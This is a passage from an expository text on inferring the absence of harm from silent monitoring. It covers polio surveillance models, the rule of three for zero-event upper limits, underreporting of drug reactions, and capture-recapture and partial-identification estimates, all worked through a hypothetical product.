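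At a design prevalence of 1 in 100,000, about 199 Australians would be infected. In the model, infection paralysed roughly 1 in 200 children under five and 1 in 100 older children. Doctors then had to notify the case and collect two stool samples in time. They collected both samples in time for 29% of notified cases, against a World Health Organization (WHO) target of 80%. The surveillance had an 8.2% chance of detecting the virus in any one month.

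Low monthly sensitivity can still add up over years of silence, although the virus may also arrive from abroad in the meantime. If q is the probability of infection after one month's silence and i is the chance of a new introduction, the probability for the start of the next month is q + i − q × i. Starting from a 50% probability of freedom, the model gave these results:

| Design prevalence and practice | After 1 silent year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
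|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000, actual practice | 72.2% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| 1 in 100,000, WHO targets met | 95.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000, actual practice | 51.4% | 56.5% | 69.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000, WHO targets met | 56.7% | 77.3% | 92.7% |

At the lower design prevalence, five years without a detection under actual practice provide almost no evidence of freedom. At the higher prevalence, the probability of freedom stops rising after about ten years, because the chance of a new introduction offsets the evidence from each further month without a detection. If i and S stay constant, the limit is (1 − i/S) / (1 − i). With Watkins and colleagues' average values of 0.0028 for i and 0.084 for S, the limit is 96.9%, slightly below the simulation's figure. Confidence in a product's safety can have a similar limit if its maker sometimes changes an ingredient or a supplier, since years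 without reports of harm from the old version are little evidence about the new one.

The model treats every month's monitoring as equally good, so it may overstate how strongly a long period without reports suggests that the harm is absent. Watkins and colleagues list the long absence of polio among the reasons Australian doctors under-reported paralysis. Doctors stop considering a harm that nobody has seen for decades, so the tree's probabilities may need to be lowered the longer a harm goes unreported.

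In July 2007 a traveller brought poliovirus to Australia from Pakistan. *Potential for the Australian and New Zealand paediatric intensive care registry* describes him as a 22-year-old student. The paralysis surveillance covered only children under 15, as Stewardson, Roberts and colleagues (2009) note in *Imported Case of Poliomyelitis, Melbourne, Australia, 2007*. He was therefore outside the group whose monitoring the model had measured, and better stool sampling among children would not have helped detect his case.

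### Where the numbers come from

*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (2024) calls scenario trees the reference method for places where an infection seems to be absent. When many components interact, a tree becomes unwieldy, and a Bayesian network can represent the same probabilities more compactly. Simulations can also model how an infection spreads and how large the outbreak is when someone finds it. Where the disease is still present in some herds, the STOC free model can use repeated tests to estimate how well the tests work and which herds are at risk.

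That last approach is the only one that draws much on its own data, so it is of little use when monitoring has detected nothing. According to the review, when the data contain no infections, such models merely return the assumptions that went into them. Analysts must then get the detection probabilities from other studies or from experts. They have almost no data on how often a disease enters a country that works to keep it out, so their estimate of that probability is partly a matter of belief. The review adds that expert estimates are hard to check, because if an infection slips through, a model's defenders can always reply that they never put the sensitivity at 100%.

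A survey can be designed to limit the damage from bad expert estimates. In *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011) planned a survey among Switzerland's 52,176 cattle farms that would have a 99% chance of detecting infectious bovine rhinotracheitis, a viral disease of cattle, if 0.2% of farms had it. A conventional random sample would have needed 2,259 farms. The team asked 15 experts how much features such as imported cattle or a location near the border raised a farm's risk, then concentrated part of the testing on the riskiest farms, which cut the sample to 1,241.

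The plan kept a random sample of 1,158 farms, which had a 90% chance of detecting the disease whether or not the experts were right. It also included 83 high-risk farms, which by the experts' figures supplied another 90% chance, so the chance of missing the disease was 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If those 83 farms were in fact no riskier than average, the survey's sensitivity would be about 91.5%, which is below the target but still fairly high. A survey of only the supposedly high-risk farms would have no such protection against the experts being wrong.

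### Testing a monitor on known outcomes

Another way to check a monitoring system, or a model of one, is to test it on a case where the answer is already known. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) did this for wild polio in Nigeria. The country recorded no cases for 23 months from August 2014 and came close to declaring the virus eliminated. In July 2016, paralysed children in the north-eastern state of Borno tested positive, and genetic evidence suggested that the virus had been circulating undetected rather than arriving from abroad.

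The model combined tests on paralysed children with tests of sewage. If prevalence was 1 in 100,000 in at least one district, the two together had a 5–9% chance of detecting the virus each month. The estimated probability that Nigeria was free of wild polio rose from 50% at the start to 85% by July 2016, although the virus was present then. After another period without detections, the probability reached 98% by August 2020, when officials certified that Nigeria had eliminated wild polio. Nightingale and colleagues consider both figures consistent with events.

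The two outcomes are consistent with the model, but they are only a weak test of it. Someone who says 85% should be wrong about one time in seven, so one such error neither confirms nor refutes the figure. The 2020 outcome is also less certain than the 2016 one, because the evidence of elimination is mostly a lack of detections, including in the years since. With a design prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the model would have given a high probability of freedom by mid-2015. Nightingale and colleagues cite the actual outcome in support of their stricter choice, so it is not a fully independent test of the result.

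An earlier model of the same period without detected cases performed much worse. Using data up to March 2015, it estimated a more than 99% chance that surveillance would find a case by the end of that year if the virus remained. The virus did remain, but surveillance found no case until July 2016. This partly answers the concern raised in the review that no missed infection can refute a model, because a miss is strong evidence against a model that predicted near-certain detection.

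Borno also shows how dependence between two kinds of testing can go unnoticed. The 2016 probability of freedom would have been 75% on the paralysis tests alone and 65% on the sewage tests alone. The combined figure of 85% is correct only if the two fail independently, but conflict had made parts of the north-east inaccessible, which could have hindered both. There was little sign of this in the official performance figures, because the rate of reported paralysis stayed well above target in most districts. Nightingale and colleagues think allowing for the dependence would delay confidence in elimination only slightly. But if the two kinds of testing had overlapped completely, the sewage tests would have added nothing to the 75%.

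### Testing a monitor on known drug harms

Product injuries need a broader test, because laboratories often cannot confirm what caused a given case. If an injury also has other causes, a regulator will look for an alert, meaning more reports than expected, and the absence of an alert counts as no detection. Drug safety researchers have compiled reference sets for testing such systems, which are lists of drugs paired with injuries. In some pairs the drug is known to cause the injury, and in others it is believed not to. The tester runs the monitoring system on both groups and counts the alerts. The second group is needed to measure false alerts, since a system that raised an alert for every pair would detect every known harm.

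Suppose a monitor flags 60 of 100 known harms and 10 of 100 harmless pairs. If it doesn't flag a new product, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44, and a 10% prior probability of harm falls to 4.7%. An alert would have raised it to 40%. If the regulator makes the monitor more sensitive, so that it flags 80 of the harms and 40 of the harmless pairs, the absence of an alert becomes better evidence of safety and lowers the probability from 10% to 3.6%, but an alert raises it only to 18%.

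The known harms should resemble the suspected one in how long they take to appear and how common the injury is without the exposure. A monitor that catches severe rashes appearing within days of the first dose may miss cancers that appear ten years later. The test should also use only reports from before each harm became public, because publicity prompts doctors to report cases they would otherwise have missed. The pairs assumed to be harmless should also be chosen carefully, because some may be harmful in ways nobody has found yet.

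Even a careful test has a bias that is hard to remove, because the list of known harms leaves out any that no existing method can detect. Suppose half of all harms are undetectable. The monitor that caught 60% of the known harms would then catch only 30% of all harms, and the absence of an alert would lower the probability of harm from 10% to 8.0% instead of 4.7%. We can't tell from any reference set whether the undetectable share is a half, a tenth or nearly nothing. Good test results are a reason to lower the 20% chance of blindness assumed for the hypothetical product if its suspected injury resembles the known harms, but a much weaker reason if it doesn't.

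A new kind of harm may go unnoticed because no doctor or vet suspects it. Doctors initially classified early cases of SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003, as influenza. Cameron and colleagues regard syndromic surveillance as one of the few tools for such cases. It involves looking for unusual patterns in symptoms, or in indirect signs such as drug sales and absences from work, so nobody has to recognise the disease first. But a pattern stands out only after a number of cases, and only if the harm affects something that somebody is already counting.

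## Setting an upper limit on a harm that has never been recorded

The regulator assumed a prior probability of 10% and an injury rate of 1 in 10,000 to conclude that a year with no recorded injuries lowers the probability of harm to 1.8%. The company and its critics may reject both assumptions. A simpler calculation uses neither, and gives the highest injury rate at which a year with no recorded injuries would still be plausible.

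### The rule of three

Suppose that n people use a product, that each runs the same risk r, and that nobody is injured. One person escapes injury with probability 1 − r, so all n escape with probability (1 − r)^n. The higher the risk, the smaller this chance becomes. By convention, the upper limit is the risk at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = −2.996. For a small risk, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so:

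r ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, trace its first discussion in a medical journal to 1975. The usual reference is Hanley and Lippman-Hand's *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The approximation is good for samples above 30, and even with 20 patients it gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact 14%. The 3 can be replaced with 2.3 for 90% confidence or 4.6 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this flexibility for small early trials.

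Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to warn fellow surgeons. They applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. One report had called keyhole surgery the "method of choice" for removing an appendix, which Eypasch and colleagues considered premature or even irresponsible on the basis of a single series.

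An upper limit with 95% confidence means that if the true rate were at the limit, monitoring would record no cases only one time in 20. It does not mean that the true rate has a 5% probability of being above the limit. A harmless product would never produce a case, so the likelihood ratio for harm at the limit versus no harm is 0.05. A regulator who started with a 10% probability of harm at that rate would end with 0.6%. One who started with 90%, perhaps because every related product had caused the injury, would end with 31%.

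### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that every injury is recorded, that the people studied resemble the people who will use the product, and that they were followed for long enough. All three assumptions often fail.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) recommends asking three things when a trial reports no adverse events: how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Checklists and active surveillance find many more adverse effects than waiting for patients to complain. If a trial report doesn't mention harms, Loke and colleagues think it is usually safest to assume that nobody looked for them or wrote them down. A trial of 300 people with no events puts the upper limit on the risk at 1 in 100, but only if the investigators would have noticed an event.

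Trials also tend to exclude the patients most likely to be harmed. The rule works for subgroups as well as whole trials, so it can show how much this matters. Suppose a trial of 3,000 people included 60 who were over 80. If no one was injured, the limit is 1 in 1,000 for the whole trial but 1 in 20 for the over-80s. If most of the drug's eventual users are over 80, the 1 in 1,000 limit is nearly irrelevant.

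Hammad and colleagues give an example of a limit based on follow-up time, for a drug suspected of causing liver failure. Its developers followed 6,000 patients for six months, or 3,000 person-years, and saw no cases, so the upper limit on the rate is 1 per 1,000 person-years. Without the drug, liver failure occurs at about 1 per 100,000 person-years, so the trials can rule out only rates at least 100 times the normal one. If the drug made liver failure 50 times as common, the expected number of cases in these trials would be 1.5, and there would be a 22% chance of seeing none.

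Even that limit assumes the risk is constant from the first day. Counting in person-years treats 6,000 people followed for six months as equivalent to 3,000 followed for a year. These trials set no limit on liver damage that begins only after nine months, or on any harm delayed by decades.

### Correcting for unrecorded cases

Incomplete detection is the easiest of these failures to correct, provided that somebody can put a number on it. If d is the detection probability, each user has a chance of r × d of being injured and appearing in the record. Putting r × d in place of r in the derivation gives:

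r ≈ 3 / (n × d)

A system that detects 6% of injuries among 300,000 users provides about as much evidence as a perfect system covering 18,000. Research on what share of drug reactions doctors report, discussed in the next section, makes any detection rate from 2% to 18% plausible for the hypothetical product.

| Detection probability | Equivalent number of fully monitored users | 95% upper limit | Injuries a year at that limit |
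|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no correction) | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 |
| 18% | 54,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 17 |
| 6% | 18,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 50 |
| 2% | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 150 |
| 0% | 0 | None | Any number |

A company that quotes the first row is claiming that at most about three people a year are injured, but if monitoring detects only 6% of injuries, the same absence of recorded injuries is compatible with 50 a year.

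The corrected limit of 1 in 6,000 is higher than the 1 in 10,000 that the regulator was worried about, so the silent year does not rule out the suspected harm at the 95% level. A product that injures 1 user in 10,000 would have a silent year 16.5% of the time, which is too often to pass the 5% test. The posterior probability of harm is still only 1.8%, because a silent year is six times as likely if the product is safe, and the regulator already thought it probably was. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would require a silent period covering 500,000 users, or 20 months at the current rate. With 2% detection, it would require 1.5 million users.

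The correction fails sooner than the bottom row of the table suggests. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that the system cannot detect the injury at all. Then the chance of receiving no reports is at least 20%, however common the injury is, so the 5% test cannot rule out any rate and there is no 95% upper limit. If the chance that the system cannot detect the injury were 3%, the upper limit would be about 1 in 4,600. To quote a 95% limit, a regulator therefore has to be at least 95% sure that the monitoring can detect the injury, however many users are added.

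### Why the limit is not an estimate

The upper limit depends heavily on the number of people studied. A surgeon with 30 uneventful operations has a limit of 10%, and a colleague with 3,000 has a limit of 0.1%, but as Eypasch and colleagues point out, the higher limit doesn't mean the first surgeon is more dangerous. Estimating how many injuries to expect requires a different number. The standard estimate, cases divided by people, doesn't help because it is zero when no cases have been recorded.

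Quigley, Revie and Dawson (2013), in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) instead, which approximates the estimate that minimizes the largest expected error. For the hypothetical product, with n corrected to 18,000, this gives a risk of 1 in 45,000, or about 7 injuries a year, compared with 50 at the upper limit.

Quigley and colleagues intend the formula 2/(5n) for comparisons. In one example, a national audit finds that 1 in 100 deaths from sepsis was avoidable. A hospital changes its procedures and then sees no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%, which is too high to show an improvement on the audit's 1%. The formula gives 0.8%, and Quigley and colleagues take this to suggest that the new procedures reduced the risk.

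That seems too generous to the hospital. If the changes had done nothing and the risk were still 1%, there would be a 61% chance of no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The formula's estimate drops below 1% after just over 40 patients without a preventable death, and a hospital that hadn't improved would get that far about two times in three. 2/(5n) is a reasonable guess at the risk, but it shouldn't be used to certify that something has become safer.

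Their objection to the rule of three is stronger. When an analyst combines several upper limits, the result is more pessimistic than the intended 5%. Suppose the regulator fears ten different injuries from the product, and the system would detect 6% of cases of each. Adding ten limits of 1 in 6,000 gives a total of 1 in 600. But because none of the ten injuries has been recorded, the rule applies to all of them together, and the limit on the total is still 1 in 6,000. Using the bottom of the detection range causes a similar problem. Pairing 2% detection with a 95% limit gives 1 in 2,000, but if 2%, 6% and 18% are equally likely, the 95% limit that allows for all three is about 1 in 3,100.

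The rule of three can also be too optimistic when an analyst applies it to a long list of harms. If 20 injuries are each slightly more common than 3/n, about one of them will probably produce no cases by chance, and an analyst who singles it out will set its limit too low. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) illustrates the problem with New Zealand health data covering 75 types of cancer, of which only 37 appeared in the sample. The crudest remedy is to divide the 5% by 75, which raises the limit from 3/n to 7.3/n. The paper develops a less severe correction that does not have to cover the whole list. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) connects this to engineering, where many components may never have failed.

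### Using what is already known

Neither 3/n nor 2/(5n) uses anything known before monitoring began. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that this knowledge should count, using an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, 12 times the old agent's risk. Few radiologists would find a risk that high plausible for a similar drug.

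Winkler and colleagues start instead from a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After updating on the 167 patients, the mean falls to 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%.

The direction is right, but a sevenfold fall is large for data on only 167 patients. An agent as risky as the old one would have caused no reactions in such a group 78% of the time. The fall comes mostly from the shape of the prior. The curve that fits those two judgements also implies a roughly two-thirds chance that the new agent's risk is below one in a million, which probably nobody believed. Winkler and colleagues show that, on the same data, several priors that statisticians use to represent ignorance give 95% points ranging from 1.8% down to almost zero. A regulator who uses a prior here should therefore publish it and show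 how the result changes under others.

Winkler and colleagues also argue that an upper limit that is cautious in one calculation can lead to underestimating a risk in another. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate. The disorder affects only 1 baby in 250,000, so using that upper limit puts her chance of having it below 2%. With the false-positive rate that Winkler and colleagues estimated after consulting medical experts, the chance is 5.3%. Overstating the false-positive rate made the illness look less likely. Similarly, a regulator who assumes the worst about how often a monitoring system raises false alerts could dismiss a real alert.

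### Labels for reactions that no trial has seen

The rule of three has an official use in Europe. Information for doctors about a medicine sorts its adverse reactions into frequency bands: very common (at least 1 in 10), common (at least 1 in 100), uncommon (at least 1 in 1,000), rare (at least 1 in 10,000) and very rare. Under the European Commission's 2009 guideline on this information, if a reaction comes to light through spontaneous reports but no trial participant had it, companies should assign the band from 3/X. X is the number of people in all the trials and studies that could have detected the reaction, including by following people for long enough. If none of 3,600 people had it, the upper limit is 1 in 1,200 and the reaction is labelled "rare".

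The guideline does not let companies calculate the band from reporting rates. Underreporting is one problem with these rates. Hammad and colleagues point out that companies also estimate the number of users from sales, and that publicity or lawsuits can bring a rush of reports.

This caution can lead to a looser limit. Suppose 3,600 people had also taken the hypothetical product in trials that would have caught every injury, and none occurred. The trials alone would give a limit of 1 in 1,200, which is looser than the 1 in 6,000 from a year of poor reporting. Ordinary use gives the tighter limit as long as the detection probability is above 1.2%. But the regulator has to be confident that it is, while the limit from the trials doesn't depend on that probability.

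The rule can also give an unseen reaction a label that makes it sound more common than it is, as Hammad and colleagues mention. Suppose a drug's trials included 2,400 people. If none of them had a particular reaction, it gets an upper limit of 1 in 800 and the label "uncommon". With one case, it would get its observed rate of 1 in 2,400 and the label "rare", and even a second case wouldn't change that label. This happens because the guideline applies the same scale to estimates for reactions seen in trials and upper limits for those that weren't.

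An unseen reaction can be labelled "very rare" only if more than 30,000 people have taken part in suitable studies, far more than most drugs have before approval. A reaction that affects one patient in a million will therefore usually carry a label suggesting that it is at least 100 times as common. The label can also understate how common a reaction is. If the trials with 3,600 participants would have missed half of all cases, the limit should have been 1 in 600, and the label "uncommon" instead of "rare".

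For exceptional cases, the guideline has a further category, "not known", for frequencies that nobody can estimate from the available data. It would often be more honest to use this category for a reaction that has not been observed, though it gives patients less information. Whichever category it uses, the company may not present the lack of reports as reassurance, because the guideline forbids claims that a specific reaction does not occur.

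## Estimating the true number of cases when most go unreported

Suppose the hypothetical product's first year had ended with 12 reports instead of none. Only the product can give rise to these reports, so the regulator would know that it causes the injury, but not how many users it has injured. At the suspected rate of 1 in 10,000, the product would have injured 30 users, and doctors would have filed about two reports if they reported 6% of injuries. Twelve reports would suggest that the product injures more people than the regulator feared, that doctors reported more than 6% of the injuries, or both.

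When there were no reports, the regulator could do little more than set an upper limit on the injury rate. With 12 reports, it can estimate the rate, but the estimate depends on what it assumes about unreported injuries.

### How much goes unreported

The 6% figure comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. These studies compared the drug reactions found by intensive searching with those that had reached a spontaneous reporting system. The median underreporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

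Doctors in general practice seemed to report a larger share of serious reactions than of reactions overall. Five studies there found a median underreporting rate of 80% for serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. But in five hospital studies, the rate for serious reactions was still 95%. Across nineteen studies that each looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%, which may be the better match for the hypothetical product if its injury is serious.

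All these rates are probably too low, because they count a reaction as unreported only if the intensive search found it. A cancer that appeared ten years later and nobody connected with the drug would not be counted.

Researchers still rely on old estimates of underreporting. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* calls its extent unknown and cites a 2006 estimate that 5–10% of reactions reach the authorities. Newer studies mostly show how much the reported share varies. In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020) estimated this share for the American system for suspected vaccine injuries. They divided the rate at which a condition was reported by its rate after vaccination in the health records of several large healthcare organisations. The table combines their results, and older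 ones they cite, with figures for severe skin reactions from *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

| Reaction | Share reported |
|---|---|
| Rash after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, United States | under 1% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, Canada | 4% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after three vaccines, United States | 12–64% |
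| Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after seven vaccines, United States | 13–76% |
| Intussusception, a bowel obstruction, after rotavirus vaccine, United States | 47% |
| Polio caused by the oral polio vaccine, United States | 68% |
| Severe skin reactions, one Australian centre | 72% |

The share of cases reported can differ even for the same reaction to the same vaccine. After the 2009 swine flu vaccination, there were 3.35 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million vaccinated men aged 17–44 in the American military, but only 0.93 per million among civilian men of the same ages. These rates are 55% and 15% of the 6.08 per million found in health records. Miller and colleagues think the military's own reporting policy may explain the difference, though the two rates are based on only five and eight reports.

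Some of the comparison rates are uncertain too. The estimate that 64% of Guillain-Barré syndrome cases after a human papillomavirus vaccine were reported depends on a single case in the health records. One case is compatible with a true rate more than five times as high, which would lower the share reported to about 12%.

*Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) made a similar comparison for drugs, using reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The share of reactions reported ranged from 0.01% to 44% for statins and exceeded 100% for some reactions to biological drugs. A share above 100% means that either the expected number of reactions was too low or some reports concerned events that the drug had not caused.

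### Why doctors do not report

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 papers and found two explanations that each appeared in about 85% of them. One was ignorance, such as not knowing how to report or believing that only serious reactions count. The other was "lethargy", the literature's term for lack of time, lack of interest and forgetting. Nearly half of the papers mentioned a belief that only well-tolerated drugs reach the market, and about as many mentioned fear of looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion. In a third of the papers, health workers thought it nearly impossible to tell whether a drug had caused a particular reaction.

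These percentages show how many papers mentioned each reason, not how many respondents gave it. In the papers that mentioned ignorance, an average of 38% of respondents gave it as a reason. The surveys may also understate lethargy, because doctors with no time to report reactions probably have no time for questionnaires either, and none of the 65 papers described the people who didn't respond.

Several of these attitudes make a new harm harder to detect than a familiar one. A doctor who reports only when sure the drug is to blame is more likely to report a reaction listed on the label than one nobody has described. A reporting rate measured on known reactions may therefore be too high for an unrecognised one. However, *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* notes that reporting also depends on how long a drug has been on the market, and doctors may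 watch a new drug more closely.

Training healthcare professionals seems to increase their reporting of adverse drug events. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) is a Cochrane systematic review of 15 studies. An education session combined with a reminder card and a report form roughly tripled the number of reports (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.9 times). In two of the studies, reports about new drugs rose almost ninefold. Shalviri and colleagues rate this evidence as low-certainty, and all 15 studies took place in large hospitals in rich countries. They could not tell whether letters to doctors work, so it was optimistic to assume, in an earlier calculation, that a warning letter would double detection of the hypothetical product.

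None of the 15 studies counted false reports. If training makes doctors report everything that happens to their patients, tripling the number of reports will not triple the number of real drug reactions reported. García-Abeijon and colleagues add that the effect of training fades, so a regulator who measured the reporting rate just after a campaign would soon be using an outdated figure.

### Harms missing from published trials

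Anyone who relies on journal articles about clinical trials will miss cases, even though trials do not depend on doctors volunteering reports. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 comparisons of published and unpublished evidence. For trials with both versions available, a median of 46% of the publications contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished documents. A reader of the publications alone would have missed between 43% and 100% of the events, with a median of 64%.

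An adverse event is any harm that occurs during or after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. If an article omits the same share of events in the treatment and placebo groups, the comparison between them can still be valid. Golder and colleagues compared 20 pooled analyses with and without unpublished data. Adding the data made 15 of them more precise. Three results became statistically significant, and one was no longer significant.

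Regulators usually lack precise estimates of rare harms. For some trials, the published version reported no adverse events, or none of a particular type, although the unpublished version did. Applying the rule of three to such an article would give an upper limit on the rate of harm based on a false count of zero. These events are already on file, unlike injuries that no doctor reported, so a regulator who can demand the full trial documents does not need to estimate them.

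### Multiplying up from the reports

The simplest way to estimate the true number of injuries is to divide the number of reports by the share of injuries that doctors report. With 12 reports and a 6% share, that gives 12 / 0.06 = 200 injuries, or 1 in 1,500 users.

| Underreporting rate | Share reported | Injuries implied by 12 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 82% (lower quartile) | 18% | 67 |
| 85% (median for specific serious reactions) | 15% | 80 |
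| 94% (median for all studies) | 6% | 200 |
| 98% (upper quartile) | 2% | 600 |

About half of Hazell and Shakir's results lie outside the range from 67 to 600, so it is not a 95% interval. The estimate is also very sensitive to small changes when the underreporting rate is high. A rate of 98% implies three times as many injuries as a rate of 94%. Even if the regulator knew that exactly 6% of injuries were reported, chance variation in the number of reports would leave a 95% range of about 100 to 350 injuries.

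Reporting varies so much between reactions and between groups of doctors that a median from other drugs is not an especially reliable guide here. It would be better to measure how often doctors report this injury. Suppose the regulator searches the records of a few hospitals and finds 40 cases, of which doctors had reported four. The share reported is then 10%, and the estimated total is 120 injuries. Because the sample is small, the 95% range for the share is 3% to 24%, so the total could be anywhere from about 50 to 430. That range is nearly as wide as the one from the literature, but it is based on the right injury, and a larger search would narrow it.

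Publicity can change the share of cases reported within weeks. In 2017 New Zealand's pharmaceutical agency, Pharmac, switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) counted the adverse reaction reports that followed. There were six a month before any media coverage, about 25 a month around the time of some critical newspaper articles, and 79 a month while television news was covering the story. Assuming that 6% of reactions were reported throughout would suggest that reactions rose from 100 a month to about 1,300. But if there were 100 reactions a month all along, the share reported rose from 6% to 79%.

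MacKrill and colleagues favour another explanation, the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a medicine to harm them develop symptoms or blame it for ones they would have had anyway. Regulators cannot use the number of reports to distinguish between these explanations. But publicity temporarily raises the detection probability, so if an injury still produces no reports while it is in the news, regulators have better evidence of safety than usual.

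### Matching two lists of cases

A regulator with two incomplete lists of cases can estimate the total using capture-recapture, without borrowing a reporting rate from other drugs. Ecologists developed this method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that specialists keep a registry containing 80 cases of the injury, and that 6 of the 12 reported cases are in it. If the reported cases are typical, the registry contains half of all cases, so there are 160:

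total = cases on list 1 × cases on list 2 / cases on both = 80 × 12 / 6 = 160

The two lists contain 86 different people, which leaves 74 on neither. With only 12 reports, the registry's true coverage could plausibly be from 21% to 79%, and the total number of cases from about 100 to 380.

Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, applied this method to kidney injuries caused by drugs at a university hospital in Amiens, France. Over six months, a search of discharge data and patient records found 445 cases, the national reporting database held 36, and 27 were in both. These counts give an estimate of 593 cases, of which doctors had reported 6.1%. That figure happens to match Hazell and Shakir's median, but it combines a reporting rate of 10.5% for injuries that began before admission with one of 3.0% for those that began in hospital.

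The method assumes that being on one list makes a case neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Rey and colleagues could not test this with two lists, but argued that it was reasonable because the department that supplied the discharge data does not usually report drug reactions. That makes it unlikely that one list supplied cases to the other, but two lists can overlap more than chance would predict even if they are compiled separately. In Amiens, 53% of the reported injuries were of the most severe grade, compared with 18% of those found only by the hospital search. If severe injuries are also easier to find in hospital records, the same patients will tend to appear on both lists.

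The effect can be large. Suppose the hypothetical product has injured 320 people, 80 severely and 240 mildly. The registry includes 70% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, for a total of 56 + 24 = 80. Doctors report 10% of the severe cases and 1 in 60 of the mild ones, for a total of 8 + 4 = 12. The expected overlap is 70% of those 8 severe cases plus 10% of those 4 mild ones, or 6. These figures are the same as before, so they give the same estimate of 160, which is half the true number.

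If both lists record severity, the regulator can apply the formula to severe and mild cases separately and recover the 80 and the 240. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops this idea, assuming that two of the lists are independent only among people with the same recorded characteristics. The correction fails if nobody recorded the characteristic that matters.

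Lists can also overlap too little, for example if patients who see a specialist rarely return to the doctors who send in reports. The estimate is then too high. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) considers too much overlap more likely in its own application, and says that the resulting underestimates are common in human rights work. It recalculates its estimate under several degrees of dependence. The same is easy to do for the hypothetical product. The table's first column compares the odds that doctors report a case that is in the registry with the odds that they report one that is not.

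| Odds of a report for registry cases, relative to other cases | Cases on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 37 | 123 |
| Equal (independence) | 74 | 160 |
| Twice as high | 148 | 234 |
| Four times as high | 296 | 382 |

All four rows fit the two lists equally well, so the regulator has to choose among them on other grounds. A third list would let analysts estimate the dependence between pairs of lists. But as *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) explains, they would still have to assume that no interaction involves all the lists at once. If the lists depend on each other in a way that no adjustment can correct, the data cannot identify the total.

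The method misses cases that had no chance of entering either list. In the scenario tree for the product, 40% of injured users never saw a doctor. If the registry and the reports both start with a doctor's visit, 160 is an estimate of only the injuries that doctors saw, and the true total is about 267. The method also fails when there are no reports, because the lists then have no overlap and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

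### Limits that assume nothing about the missing people

Both methods described so far fill the gap in the data with an assumption. The economist Charles Manski recommends first working out what the data show without one. Suppose the regulator picks 1,000 users at random and traces 900, of whom 9 have the injury. If none of the other 100 was injured, the rate is 9 in 1,000, or 0.9%. If all of them were, it is 109 in 1,000, or 10.9%. The rate among the 1,000 users must lie between the two.

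Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls this partial identification, because the data narrow the possibilities without settling on one number. The general formula is:

P(injured) = P(injured | traced) × P(traced) + P(injured | untraced) × P(untraced)

The data supply everything except P(injured | untraced), which could be anything from 0 to 1. The gap between the limits therefore equals the share of untraced users, here 10 percentage points. A bigger sample reduces random error, but the gap stays the same if the regulator still loses track of one user in ten.

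Assumptions about the untraced users narrow the range:

| Assumption about the 100 untraced users | Injury rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% to 10.9% |
| At most ten times as likely to be injured as traced users | 0.9% to 1.9% |
| At least as likely, and at most three times as likely | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| Exactly as likely | 1.0% |

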